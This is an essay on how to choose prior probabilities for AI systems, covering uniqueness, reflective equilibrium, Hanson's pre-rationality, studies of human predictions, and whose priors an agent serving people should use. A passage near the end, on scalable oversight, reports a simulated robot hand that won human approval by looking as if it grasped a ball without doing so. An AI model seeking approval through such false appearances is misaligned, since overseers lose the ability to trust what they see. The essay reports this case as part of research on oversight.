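If we pick experts because they have usually been right, their record justifies the prior, and their endorsement is only a sign that it is justified. The philosopher J. D. Trout drops endorsement and judges ways of reasoning by how efficiently and reliably they lead to significant true beliefs. By that standard, a casino's statisticians reason much better than Coppée. But "green" and "grue" have identical records so far, so we can't use past reliability to choose between them either.

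### Uniqueness and permissivism

Perhaps more than one prior is rational. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to any claim. Permissivists hold that some bodies of evidence allow more than one. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, give the example of the bony plates and spikes on a *Stegosaurus*. Some palaeobiologists think the plates and spikes regulated the animal's temperature, others that they were for defence, and others that they helped the dinosaurs recognise each other. These researchers all have the same evidence, and none of them seems irrational.

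The philosopher Roger White objects that if my evidence allows me either to believe or to disbelieve something, then which I do will depend on an arbitrary factor unrelated to the truth. I could even switch back and forth as I pleased. Permissivists reply that evidence supports a conclusion only relative to a set of standards, such as how much weight to give simplicity, or how much risk of error to accept in order to believe more truths. A prior is one way to represent such standards. A person's standards and evidence together may leave her only one rational belief, so she can't switch at will, even though someone with other standards could rationally disagree.

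This reply works better for a person than for someone designing a machine. A person already has standards, but a designer has to choose the machine's standards and can't justify that choice by appealing to standards the machine doesn't have yet. If several priors are equally rational, she needs some other reason to pick one, such as wanting the machine to reason as its users do.

Uniqueness, the view that only one prior is rational, gives human priors no special status. People's priors differ, so at most one of them is exactly right, and perhaps none is. A machine's prior would be rational if it was the correct one, however alien it seemed, and human agreement would at best be evidence about which prior that is. It is also unclear how anyone could identify the correct prior. Michael Titelbaum argued in 2010 that a single correct standard of evidence would have to treat "green" differently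 from "grue". We couldn't learn from observation which words to favour, because we would need to know that already to tell what our observations support. A defender of uniqueness must then either say, much as Carnap did, that we know which words to favour without evidence, or accept that we can't always work out what our evidence supports.

If permissivism is true, a machine could draw conclusions that we find bizarre and still be rational. But a permissivist can reject a prior that makes learning from experience impossible, without holding that only one prior is rational. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, conclude that the usual motivations for uniqueness either rest on a misunderstanding of permissivism or assume what they are supposed to prove. Permissivists do need, however, to say which priors are permissible. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* criticizes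 them for looking for counterexamples to uniqueness and neglecting this question. Without an answer, we can't tell whether a machine's unfamiliar prior is a rational alternative to ours or a mistake.

### Reflection under what conditions?

People have some mistaken views about things like dice, and an AI shouldn't copy them. It is more plausible that an AI should have the prior people would endorse on reflection. That could mean the prior one person would accept after an afternoon of working through the problem, or the prior a group would accept after a century of research with every library and many assistants available. Different people might also endorse different priors on reflection, which raises the separate question of whose priors to use.

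The prior someone reaches on reflection can also depend on the order in which she considers her judgements. Suppose a doctor believes that she should always prefer a single diagnosis that explains every symptom, but is inclined to think that the patients in three old cases each had two illnesses. If she goes through the cases one at a time, she may dismiss each judgement as a slip, because one slip is more plausible than a faulty rule. If she considers all three together, she may drop the rule. Her rules and judgements end up consistent either way, but she will approach her next patient with a different prior. Goodman called this adjustment "delicate", and Stich and Nisbett complain that he gave no guidance on how to do it.

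Abram Demski (2018), in a comment on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, describes a similar gap in game theory. He compares a condition that Robin Hanson proposed for rational priors to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach or how they could get there, but nobody should have expected Nash to solve all of that when he first proposed the idea. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can ask for the same patience. They could also count an assumption as endorsed only if it survives reflection in most orders, though this might leave too few assumptions to make up a whole prior.

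Giving people more information creates another problem, because a prior should not already include the evidence that will update it. Suppose a detective starts with even odds that the butler is guilty, then finds a fingerprint that is nine times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Her odds should become 9:1. But if she hears about the fingerprint first, reflects, and reports 9:1 as her prior, a machine that then updates on the fingerprint will arrive at 81:1. People choosing a prior for a machine can use any argument they like, but they have to set aside the data the machine will learn from, which is hard if they have already seen it.

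### The best prior available

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote an explanation of Christiano's scheme for learning the prior, defends this kind of reflection on practical grounds. One critic objected that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes agreed that people aren't great at it, but replied that science is mostly a way of collecting evidence. Scientists still need a prior, she argued, to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the evidence, and they prefer simple and elegant ones.

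The scheme would also use amplification, in which AI assistants help a person with a hard question by answering parts of it. Barnes argued that we have no way of getting a better prior than the best one a person with this help can come up with. If that person thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could just use the network's. In theory, then, their choice should be at least as good as the network's prior, and sometimes better.

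This follows only if she can tell which prior is better. Suppose the network has the better prior on 70 of 100 questions. If she picks the better prior 80 per cent of the time, whichever it is, she will have it on 80 questions. At 60 per cent, she will have it on only 60, fewer than if she had always used the network. Barnes suggests making her task easier by asking her only whether some change would improve a prior, so that she never has to calculate one. Barnes wasn't sure how much of an obstacle would remain.

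A defender of Barnes can ask who would decide to use the network throughout. Yudkowsky similarly writes that even if he trusted a computer program over his own brain, the decision to trust it would still be his. Someone chooses whatever prior a machine gets, and it seems better to choose it with thought and help. But an engineer who trains a network and accepts whatever prior it ends up with has also made a choice. If careful people would be right only 60 per cent of the time, her quick decision gives the better result. Some human judgement is therefore unavoidable, but more of it doesn't always improve the result.

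Barnes's argument supports a procedure for choosing a prior, but gives very little support to the priors people now have. If people with good assistance studied a network's prior and adopted it on every question, we would have to accept the result, even if nobody had believed any of it before. If they kept some human assumption, such as that emeralds stay green, it would be because it still seemed right to them after the comparison, not because it was human.

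### Keeping every level open to correction

Someone still has to decide what counts as good help and when the reflection is over. Demski's 2020 proposal, learning normativity, tries to avoid treating anyone's judgement as final. He compares the problem to learning a language. Speakers make mistakes, and grammar books contain errors and omissions, so a learner has no perfect source to copy. Yet people learn to speak correctly, and can even learn to correct their teachers.

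A system built on this idea would take feedback on its answers, its reasoning, and how it interprets feedback, and would treat all of this feedback as fallible. Suppose it predicts that a drug will work, and a doctor marks the prediction wrong. A second doctor says the system trusts small trials too much. A third says the first doctor marks carelessly late in the evening. The system might restore its prediction, lower its prior for results from small trials, and give less weight to the first doctor's late-evening marks. If it later learned that the third doctor had a grudge against the first, it could give those marks their original weight again.

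This resembles Goodman's mutual adjustment, but with more levels and no required stopping point. It makes a mistake in the starting prior less serious, provided somebody notices it. But the system needs a way to interpret the first feedback it receives. "Trust people's corrections" and "trust people's corrections until time t" fit all the feedback before t equally well. People can rule out the second by telling the system not to adopt it, but they can't list every alternative like it.

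Under this proposal, too, the result depends on the order in which the system learns things. If the system had heard about the grudge first, it might have discounted the third doctor from the start and never learned that the evening marks were careless. Both versions of the system would remain open to correction but would disagree about whose corrections to trust.

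## Do the origins and track record of human priors speak for them?

A thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature because of how the thermometer works. Human priors could be evidence about the world in the same way. If the processes that formed them usually produce accurate expectations, a designer has a reason to copy them that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. She can look for evidence of this reliability in the history of the priors, or in how well people have predicted so far.

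### Selection and experience

Animals that expected fire to burn and solid ground to hold them left more descendants than those that expected the opposite. People then add detail from experience, as when a cook learns how long cakes take to bake. Human expectations are therefore probably better than random guesses.

But natural selection favours expectations that help an animal survive, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy by running from a rustle in the grass, and 100 by staying put if the rustle is a leopard. It should run whenever the probability of a leopard is above 1 per cent. If the true probability is 5 per cent, an animal that puts it at 5 per cent and one that puts it at 50 per cent will both run every time, so they will survive equally well. The second animal's mistake harms it only if the same belief also guides some other choice, such as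 whether to drink at a nearby pool.

To debunk a belief by pointing to its cause, a critic has to show that the cause had no suitable connection with the truth. Naming the cause is not enough. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because she remembers that its name is Owen. Her memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it.

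The philosopher Sharon Street tries to show this for values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against the view that some things are worth doing whatever anyone's attitudes are. If natural selection had nothing to do with such truths, she says, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. Her opponents might reply that selection helped our ancestors to recognise what was truly valuable, but Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. She also does not think reflection would correct our values, because we can only test them against other values from the same source.

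Street treats ordinary facts differently. She thinks it is perfectly clear why noticing a fire or a predator helps a creature survive. But she points out that many truths are useless to an organism. Most organisms would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the ability would use energy. Selection therefore gives us much more reason to trust our expectations about everyday objects than our expectations about atoms or galaxies.

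Priors are harder to classify than beliefs about fires, because they include views about what counts as evidence for what. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street, that her argument would undermine objective reasons for belief as well as for action. People who give this response mean it as an objection, since they find it absurd that our attitudes could determine what we have reason to believe. But a bold critic of human priors could accept the result and say that we treat past cases as a guide to new ones only because ancestors who did so survived.

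The evolutionary explanation of our habit of inference works only if many of our ancestors' predictions came true. People who went back to a spring because they had found water there survived because there was water there again. We have to mention that the habit got things right to explain how it spread, whereas we can explain how parental care spread without asking whether it is really valuable. So the debunking argument is much weaker against expectations that our ancestors' lives tested than it is against values. But the history of selection gives us no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", since both have the same record so far.

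### Pre-rationality

People's priors also differ, and some of the differences are due to chance. One sister may be more optimistic than another because of the genes she happened to inherit. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to a more extreme case, in which you learn that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random. You would probably want to reverse the change.

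Hanson (2006) turned this thought into a formal condition in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. In standard Bayesian models everyone knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody can assign a probability to having had a different one. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage at which a reasoner doesn't yet know which priors she and others will receive. Her probabilities at that stage, called her pre-prior, cover both ordinary events and how people might get their priors.

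Let qᵢ be the pre-prior of reasoner i, let p₁ to p_N be the priors that the N reasoners receive, and let E be any ordinary event. The pre-rationality condition is

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

In words, if she began with her pre-prior and then learned which priors everybody had received, she would arrive at exactly the probability that her own prior gives to E. This has to hold for every set of priors they might have received, including those they didn't. We learn about genes and upbringing only during our lives, so Hanson also gives a version with background information B:

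qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N, B) = pᵢ(E | B)

Only her own prior appears on the right-hand side, so once she knows that prior, learning anyone else's gives her no more information about E.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first astronomer's prior gives this a probability of 0.7 and the second's gives it 0.3. By the condition, the first astronomer's pre-prior must give an infinite universe a probability of 0.7 if the priors are assigned this way, and 0.3 if they are swapped. He must therefore believe that his own prior is connected with the size of the universe, and that his colleague's is connected with it only through his. The second astronomer must believe the reverse.

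Neither belief fits what we know about heredity. Genes for optimism, if there are any, are no more likely to be inherited in universes where optimism is appropriate, and the rules of inheritance are the same for all siblings. If the astronomers agree that swapping their priors would be no evidence about the universe, then the two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, have to be equal. Since they aren't, at least one astronomer must change his prior. Hanson concludes that reasoners who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

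For example, a programmer might toss a fair coin to set a robot's prior that a certain star has a planet, choosing 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails. The robot later learns this. The condition requires its pre-prior to give the planet a probability of 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. But the coin has nothing to do with the planet, so the two probabilities must be equal. To keep these priors and satisfy the condition, the robot would have to believe that the coin had a 90 per cent chance of landing heads if the planet exists, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. If it instead accepts that the coin is unrelated to the planet, it can't simply keep the prior it was given.

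A good argument supports this verdict if we again measure error by squared distance from the truth. Whether or not the planet exists, one of the two numbers has an error of 0.01 and the other 0.81, so the coin toss gives an average error of 0.41. A prior of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 in either case. So before the toss, anyone who wants an accurate robot should prefer to install 0.5, whatever she thinks about the planet.

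After the toss, the robot has no such reason to change. A robot with a prior of 0.9 calculates an expected error of 0.09 if it keeps that prior and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5. A robot with a prior of 0.1 gets the same figures. Both obey the laws of probability, and each expects to lose accuracy by moving toward the other's prior.

The pre-rationality condition doesn't specify where the robot should move. It would be satisfied whether both versions of the robot ended at 0.5 or both ended at 0.99. This difficulty is behind a question from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed a similar robot: if we want to be pre-rational and find that we aren't, how do we get there? Dai compared the gap to one in expected utility theory, which requires us to act as if we were maximising expected utility but doesn't specify what to do if we start without consistent probabilities and preferences.

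Dai also thought that the condition commits an agent to believing that a rational process created it. Hanson replied that he didn't see much connection, and that the point was to take account of information about one's origins. But Dai's worry has some force. Suppose a careful programmer gives a robot an excellent prior, but if she had been ill that day, a careless colleague would have given it a wild one. The robot fails the condition because it doesn't think her illness would have made the wild prior's predictions any more likely to come true, yet nothing seems wrong with the prior it has.

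Demski shares Hanson's intuition that the coin-toss robot is in a bad position, but admits he has no idea how the repair should work. One of his doubts is that a pre-prior is our own extrapolation from an agent's beliefs, not something an actual agent has, so it is unclear why the agent should care whether its prior agrees with the pre-prior. He also notes that Hanson relies on background information such as the facts of genetics without explaining what a prior must be like for that information to correct it.

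Demski's most helpful example is a robot whose memory is sometimes altered by cosmic rays. Its designers could choose its prior so that, when it found evidence that a ray had hit a particular memory cell, it would distrust the belief stored there and restore the earlier one. This works because the designers prepared the robot for this kind of damage. Demski also thinks it reasonable for two people to do something like averaging their beliefs if they find that those beliefs differ only because of genetic chance. He doesn't think it similarly reasonable to average their values, though he accepts that the line between beliefs and values is blurred.

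In the comments on Demski's post, Hanson answered that becoming fully rational from any starting point is too hard a problem to solve all at once, and that he was adding one constraint to a slowly growing collection. Demski pointed out that Dai had asked a narrower question, about what could lead a robot that already satisfied the usual constraints to satisfy this one as well.

The condition gives someone designing a machine a reason not to copy accidental features of human priors. Hanson suggests that a prior based on the average genetic attitudes of the species may satisfy it, while one based on an individual's variations doesn't. But everyone in a species could share the same mistake. The argument from symmetry also doesn't help much in comparing people with neural networks, because their priors have very different origins. For that comparison, we need to know how well each prior predicts.

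### Predicting everyday quantities

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested this by asking two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, to predict everyday totals, each from a single number. Students predicted, for example, how much a film would take altogether if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5. Each student answered one question about each of five kinds of quantity, and the researchers varied the number in the question from student to student.

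The right way to answer depends on how the totals are distributed. Men's life spans cluster around 75 years, so that is a sensible prediction for a man of 18 and also for one of 39. Film takings are different, because most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. Such totals roughly follow a power law, in which the prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ) for some positive number γ. If we are equally likely to come across a film at any point in its earnings, then after seeing takings of t, the probability that the total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the median prediction:

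x = 2^(1/γ) × t

For real films the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $10 million should reach about $15 million. The same rule applied to people would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15.

The researchers collected real data, including the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems, and calculated the best predictions from them. The students' median answers were indistinguishable from these predictions for life spans, film lengths, film takings, poems and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives. They were also close for baking times, whose distribution follows no simple formula. The researchers couldn't use the answers about marriages, because 52 per cent of the students said the marriage would last forever.

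The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. The best rule is to add a constant to the years the pharaoh has already ruled, and the students' answers had this form but were too high. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years. A prior based on that answer gives a constant of about 12 years, whereas one based on the historical record gives about 6. With the larger constant, the rule closely matched the students' predictions. The students seem to have known what kind of distribution to expect but not its scale, perhaps because they reasoned from modern monarchs and made too little allowance for how short lives were in ancient Egypt.

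These impressive results are averages over many people who each answered once about each quantity. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that much less knowledge could produce the same medians. In their model, each person remembers two cases and answers with the smallest remembered value that is still possible. Someone who remembers relatives dying at 70 and 89 predicts that a man of 50 will die at 70. If both remembered values are too small, the person adds a fixed proportion to the number in the question. Individuals would often be badly wrong, but their combined answers fitted the students' medians even better than the Bayesian calculation did.

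To distinguish the two accounts, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, asked the same people repeatedly and used each answer to set the next question. If someone predicted that a man would live to 80, the next question would give a man's age as a random number up to 80. If a person draws each answer from an accurate posterior, her answers will come to be distributed like her prior over many rounds. A person with two fixed memories, say of life spans of 70 and 89, will get stuck, because once the age falls below 70 she will answer 70, the next age will be 70 or less, and she will answer 70 again.

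People's answers didn't fit the two-memory model, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals know a fair amount about these distributions. The result is strong evidence against two fixed memories, but it doesn't rule out people recalling a fresh pair of cases for every question. The researchers rejected that variant because it gives up the idea that each person has access to only a few cases. If individuals have accurate priors, a machine could learn one from a single well-informed person, but if only the average is accurate, it would have to learn from many people. Its prior for life spans would then be more accurate than any of theirs.

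Either way, the study mostly concerns things the students had met before, such as film earnings, which people have to learn about. The results support the priors that people bring to familiar questions after years of experience, but they provide less evidence about the assumptions people needed in order to learn from that experience.

### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, studied more basic expectations by changing a game so that players could no longer rely on them. In the original game, the player has to collect a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and enemies on the way. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They made altered versions with the same structure and the same shortest route to the door, and gave each version to 120 new players recruited online. Most of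 the versions below changed only the game's appearance, but in one, the ladders looked normal and required a different sequence of key presses.

| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Patterns like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
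| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is patterned, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Knowing what keys are for helped, but players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. In the version with no cues, so many players gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Some of those who finished said they had managed it only by memorising the game.

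To check whether the altered games were just harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave a learning program similar versions of a smaller game. Removing the meanings of objects, their distinctness or the cues about where one could walk made no significant difference to its performance. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to a network design that builds in a preference for visual similarity. The program had very few other priors for the changes to disrupt. On two simple games of this kind, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program took about 4 million on each.

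The study shows how much people depend on their priors, but it is weaker evidence that those priors are true of the world. People design games for other people and draw ladders to look like ladders, so players' expectations succeed partly because the designers share them. The broader assumptions have better independent support. Two-month-old infants already expect objects to move as connected wholes, and the researchers note that the expectations children acquire earliest were the ones players did worst without. Those assumptions also work for things nobody designed, such as stones and animals.

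### Where human expectations do badly

People are less reliable at predicting growth. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one person learned a relationship between two quantities, and that person's answers were then used to teach the next person. Some of these chains began with a falling line, some with a curve and some with random points. Within eight generations, they had all become a rising straight line. The experiment didn't test exponential growth, but it suggests why people underestimate it. If an outbreak has 100, 200 and then 400 cases on successive days, someone who extends the last step in a straight line expects 1,800 cases a week later. If the number keeps doubling, there will be 51,200.

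Very small probabilities are hard to get right for a different reason. Suppose people run a risk a thousand times in their lives. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 each time, about 90 per cent will never experience it. If the chance is one in a million, 99.9 per cent won't. A lifetime without disaster is therefore only about 1.1 times as probable if the risk is the lower one, so it hardly helps anyone tell the two risks apart, even though one is a hundred times the other. Selection helps little either, since a mistake about such a small risk rarely affects whether someone survives.

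In quantum physics, even the assumption that an object follows a single path fails, which our ancestors didn't need to know to survive. Suppose a detector behind a screen with two slits counts 100 electrons an hour when only the left slit is open, and 100 when only the right one is. Most people would expect 200 with both open, but the actual count can be anything from nearly zero to about 400, depending on where the detector is.

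Copying people's untrained expectations would give a machine these mistakes too, but people have corrected many of them. An epidemiologist uses a growth equation instead of her hunch, and physicists accepted quantum theory because experiments made the old picture very improbable. If we copy these experts, the machine gets the corrected expectations. This is a reason to prefer endorsed priors to untrained ones wherever people have had the chance to find out that they were wrong. For a new kind of risk that nobody has measured, there may be no corrected prior to copy.

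The strength of a copied prior matters as well as its content. Dubey and colleagues made another game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much because it came across the hidden rewards. The players' guess was sensible, but they held it so firmly that they never saw the evidence against it. A better way to copy such a guess may be to take the general shape of the distribution from people but leave its scale very uncertain. In the pharaoh example, a list of actual reigns would then soon correct the students' mistake.

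## Whose priors should an agent acting for people use?

A designer might want a machine to use people's priors when it acts for them, even knowing that the machine's own prior predicts better. Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a house. She has views on whether the river will flood and whether prices will fall, and she will live with the result. If the agent relies on its own views instead, it takes a decision that was hers to make, even if the house turns out to be a good buy. She will also find it harder to predict what the agent will do or to notice when it goes wrong.

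This argument is weakest when a client's mistake would defeat her own purpose. If she tells a taxi driver to take a bridge that collapsed overnight, he serves her better by taking another road, because she wants to reach the other side. But he has to separate what she wants from what she believes, and he may not be able to do that from her choices alone.

### Beliefs and values in the same choice

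A farmer thinks next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. A sack of grain would be worth twice as much to her in a dry year, when food is scarce. If a contract pays w sacks in a wet year and d sacks in a dry one, its value to her is

½ × 1 × w + ½ × 2 × d = ½w + d

Her neighbour values a sack equally in either year, but he gives a dry year a probability of 2/3. The contract's value to him is

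⅓ × w + ⅔ × d = ⅔ × (½w + d)

His figure is always two-thirds of hers, so they rank every set of contracts in the same order, and nobody could tell from their choices which of them expects a drought. New evidence doesn't reveal this either. Suppose they both see a forecast that is three times as probable before a wet year as before a dry one. Her probabilities become 3/4 for a wet year and 1/4 for a dry one. Multiplying these by her values of 1 and 2 gives a ratio of 3:2. His odds on a wet year go from 1:2 to 3:2, so they still make the same choices.

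The difference matters once an agent tries to correct their beliefs. Given a choice between 10 sacks if the year is wet and 8 sacks if it is dry, both would choose the second offer. Suppose their agent learns from a reliable weather service that the probability of a dry year is 40 per cent. By the farmer's values, the first offer is worth 6 and the second 6.4, so she should still take the second. By the neighbour's values, they are worth 6 and 3.2, so he should switch. To correct people's beliefs, an agent therefore has to separate those beliefs from their values, which it doesn't need to do if it only copies their choices.

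Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines a famous case of this kind. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and asks a decision theorist to work it out from his bets. Suppose he thinks the chance of success is 50 per cent. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, the theorist will infer from his bets that he puts it at 67 per cent. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will see no point in betting on failure, so he will look certain of success.

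His bets may even fit no set of probabilities. Suppose he would become more cautious about money if she died, so that x dollars would then be worth √x to him instead of x. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on a 10 per cent chance that can come up only if she lives than on the operation failing. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on the operation failing. Read as probabilities, his choices put the chance of failure below 10 per cent in the first case and above it in the second.

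Leonard Savage, whose theory the decision theorist is using, replied that we should describe the prizes more fully, for example as "$50 and the operation has failed". But the theory would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible prospects, such as receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" after it has failed. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead proposed asking him to compare imaginary lotteries with stated chances, such as a 30 per cent chance of $50 and a living wife. Because these comparisons don't depend on his own beliefs, they show how much he values money in each case, and the theorist can divide those values out of his real bets. This recovers the 50 per cent if he would enjoy money half as much. But he has to report what he would prefer if he held beliefs that he doesn't hold, and no actual choice can confirm his answer. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must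 use preferences that go beyond choices.

### Priors as caring

Perhaps there is ultimately no fact about where belief ends and value begins. Wei Dai considers this possibility in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, meaning complete histories the universe might have. On the usual view, one world is real and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. But before we have any evidence, we know nothing about how that world came to be real, so any particular weights seem arbitrary. Dai finds the same fault with the view that all the worlds are real and we are uncertain which one we are in, and with the view that some worlds are more real than others. He leans towards a fourth view, that every possible world is real and a prior expresses how much we care about each. This is arbitrary too, but we usually let people have arbitrary values.

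On this view, someone who expects emeralds to stay green cares more about the worlds where they do. A machine with a different prior would override her values, so it should adopt her prior for the same reason it should adopt her other goals.

But this seems to give up accuracy, because no prior could then be mistaken. One reader asked Dai why he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out as he would like. Dai replied by asking whether the reader would really put all his money into lottery tickets if he learned that every possible world was real. If he wouldn't, he must already care about worlds where he loses. This is a good reason to think few people have such a prior, but it doesn't show that someone who had one would be mistaken. The reader added that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which most people would call evidence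 against it.

Dai's suggestion also applies only to the weights we start with before seeing any evidence. The students who overestimated the reigns of pharaohs were mistaken about Egypt, not expressing a special concern for worlds where pharaohs reigned longer. An agent acting for them should use the correct figure.

### Mistakes or unusual goals

The farmer and the surgeon choose well, given what they believe and value, but real people also reason badly, which gives an observer another unknown. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes the person's biases. Suppose a man plays chess every evening and usually loses. He may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and be good at losing. He may also have no goal and move the pieces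 out of habit. Any goal fits his behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Any program that describes a goal and a planner must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and some absurd pairs need little more than that. In one such pair, the goal is to make exactly the moves he makes, and the planner always does whatever is most rewarding at that moment. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity hardly distinguishes wanting to win from wanting to lose. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must include how strong each of his biases is. They don't prove this, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language. But they make a strong case that an observer needs assumptions about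 what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and can't get these from behaviour. People must already share some such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the methods economists and computer scientists use to infer people's goals and beliefs from their choices, and shows how little an observer can learn from those choices alone. With ten possible situations and three possible actions, a complete record of how often someone takes each action in each situation contains 20 independent numbers, while her goals, beliefs and patience involve more than 300. Researchers can make progress by treating one of these unknowns as known. In tennis, it is safe to assume that the server wants to win the game, and researchers have used this assumption to infer what professionals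 believe about where to aim. Economists often assume instead that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and infer their goals, but this doesn't help a designer who suspects that the beliefs are wrong.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests training a system on people's behaviour in tasks where their goals are known, so that it learns to infer their goals from behaviour in other tasks. This depends on people making similar mistakes in both sets of tasks. People also improve with practice, so an early mistake may be weak evidence of what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning. It proves that some methods have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

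An agent can also use a person's beliefs to interpret her approval while acting on more accurate beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it from videos sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If the system knew that they believed they had seen a grasp, it could infer that they liked grasping, and then use the ball's true position to grasp it. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. They accept that nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly, so they look for models flexible enough to include the right description among others.

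*The Pointers Problem*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, raises a deeper difficulty. People value things that appear in their own model of the world, and that model may be wrong about what exists. A woman who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are. An agent that uses her model will waste its efforts on ghosts, while one that uses a better model will find nothing in it that matches what she cares about. Trees are easier, because even an agent with a very different model could recognise the pattern she calls a tree. An agent with its own prior therefore needs to translate her concepts into its own. Where the translation fails, it has to ask her what she wants instead, or estimate what she would want on reflection.

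### When the agent knows more

People often pay for someone else's probability estimates. For example, a patient might think there is an even chance that she has a rare disease, while her doctor knows that only one in 100 people with her symptoms has it. She then tests positive, a result that is ten times as probable if she has the disease as if she doesn't. The patient's odds become 10:1, or about 91 per cent, while the doctor's become 10:99, or about 9 per cent. If the treatment is dangerous, she would want the doctor to act on the 9 per cent.

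The patient can accept the doctor's answer without preferring an expert's prior to her own. The doctor's figure of one in 100 comes from medical records, and she would probably adopt it if she saw them. Even if she couldn't follow the records, she might believe that when this doctor gives patients a 9 per cent chance of a disease, about 9 per cent of them turn out to have it. Then she ought to accept the doctor's figure by her own standards. An agent that began with her prior and took all this evidence into account would reach the doctor's answer.

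Two doctors with the same records might still disagree because one gives more weight to simple explanations. The patient could compare their past results, but for a new disease there might be none, and she would have to judge which doctor's assumptions seemed more sensible. Similarly, if the financial adviser's theory of interest rates still sounded absurd to her client, only a long record of success would give him a reason to trust her.

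The doctor's case is therefore a strong argument against acting on a client's present beliefs, but a much weaker one against relying on the assumptions she uses to judge evidence. The argument against those assumptions is stronger if they are bad enough. Suppose a woman is certain that all doctors forge their records, so no record of success could persuade her to trust them. An agent that shared her prior would never send her to a doctor. Many people would accept this if only her own health were at stake, but few would let the agent use the same prior to decide whether her child sees a doctor.

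### Combining different priors

If a machine serves many people, it may have to combine their priors. Linear pooling averages their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product of their probabilities) and then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of logarithmic pooling with two experts and three possible outcomes. The table shows this example with the linear average added.

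| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Second expert | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Linear pool | 67.5% | 20.5% | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | 75% | 15% | 10% |

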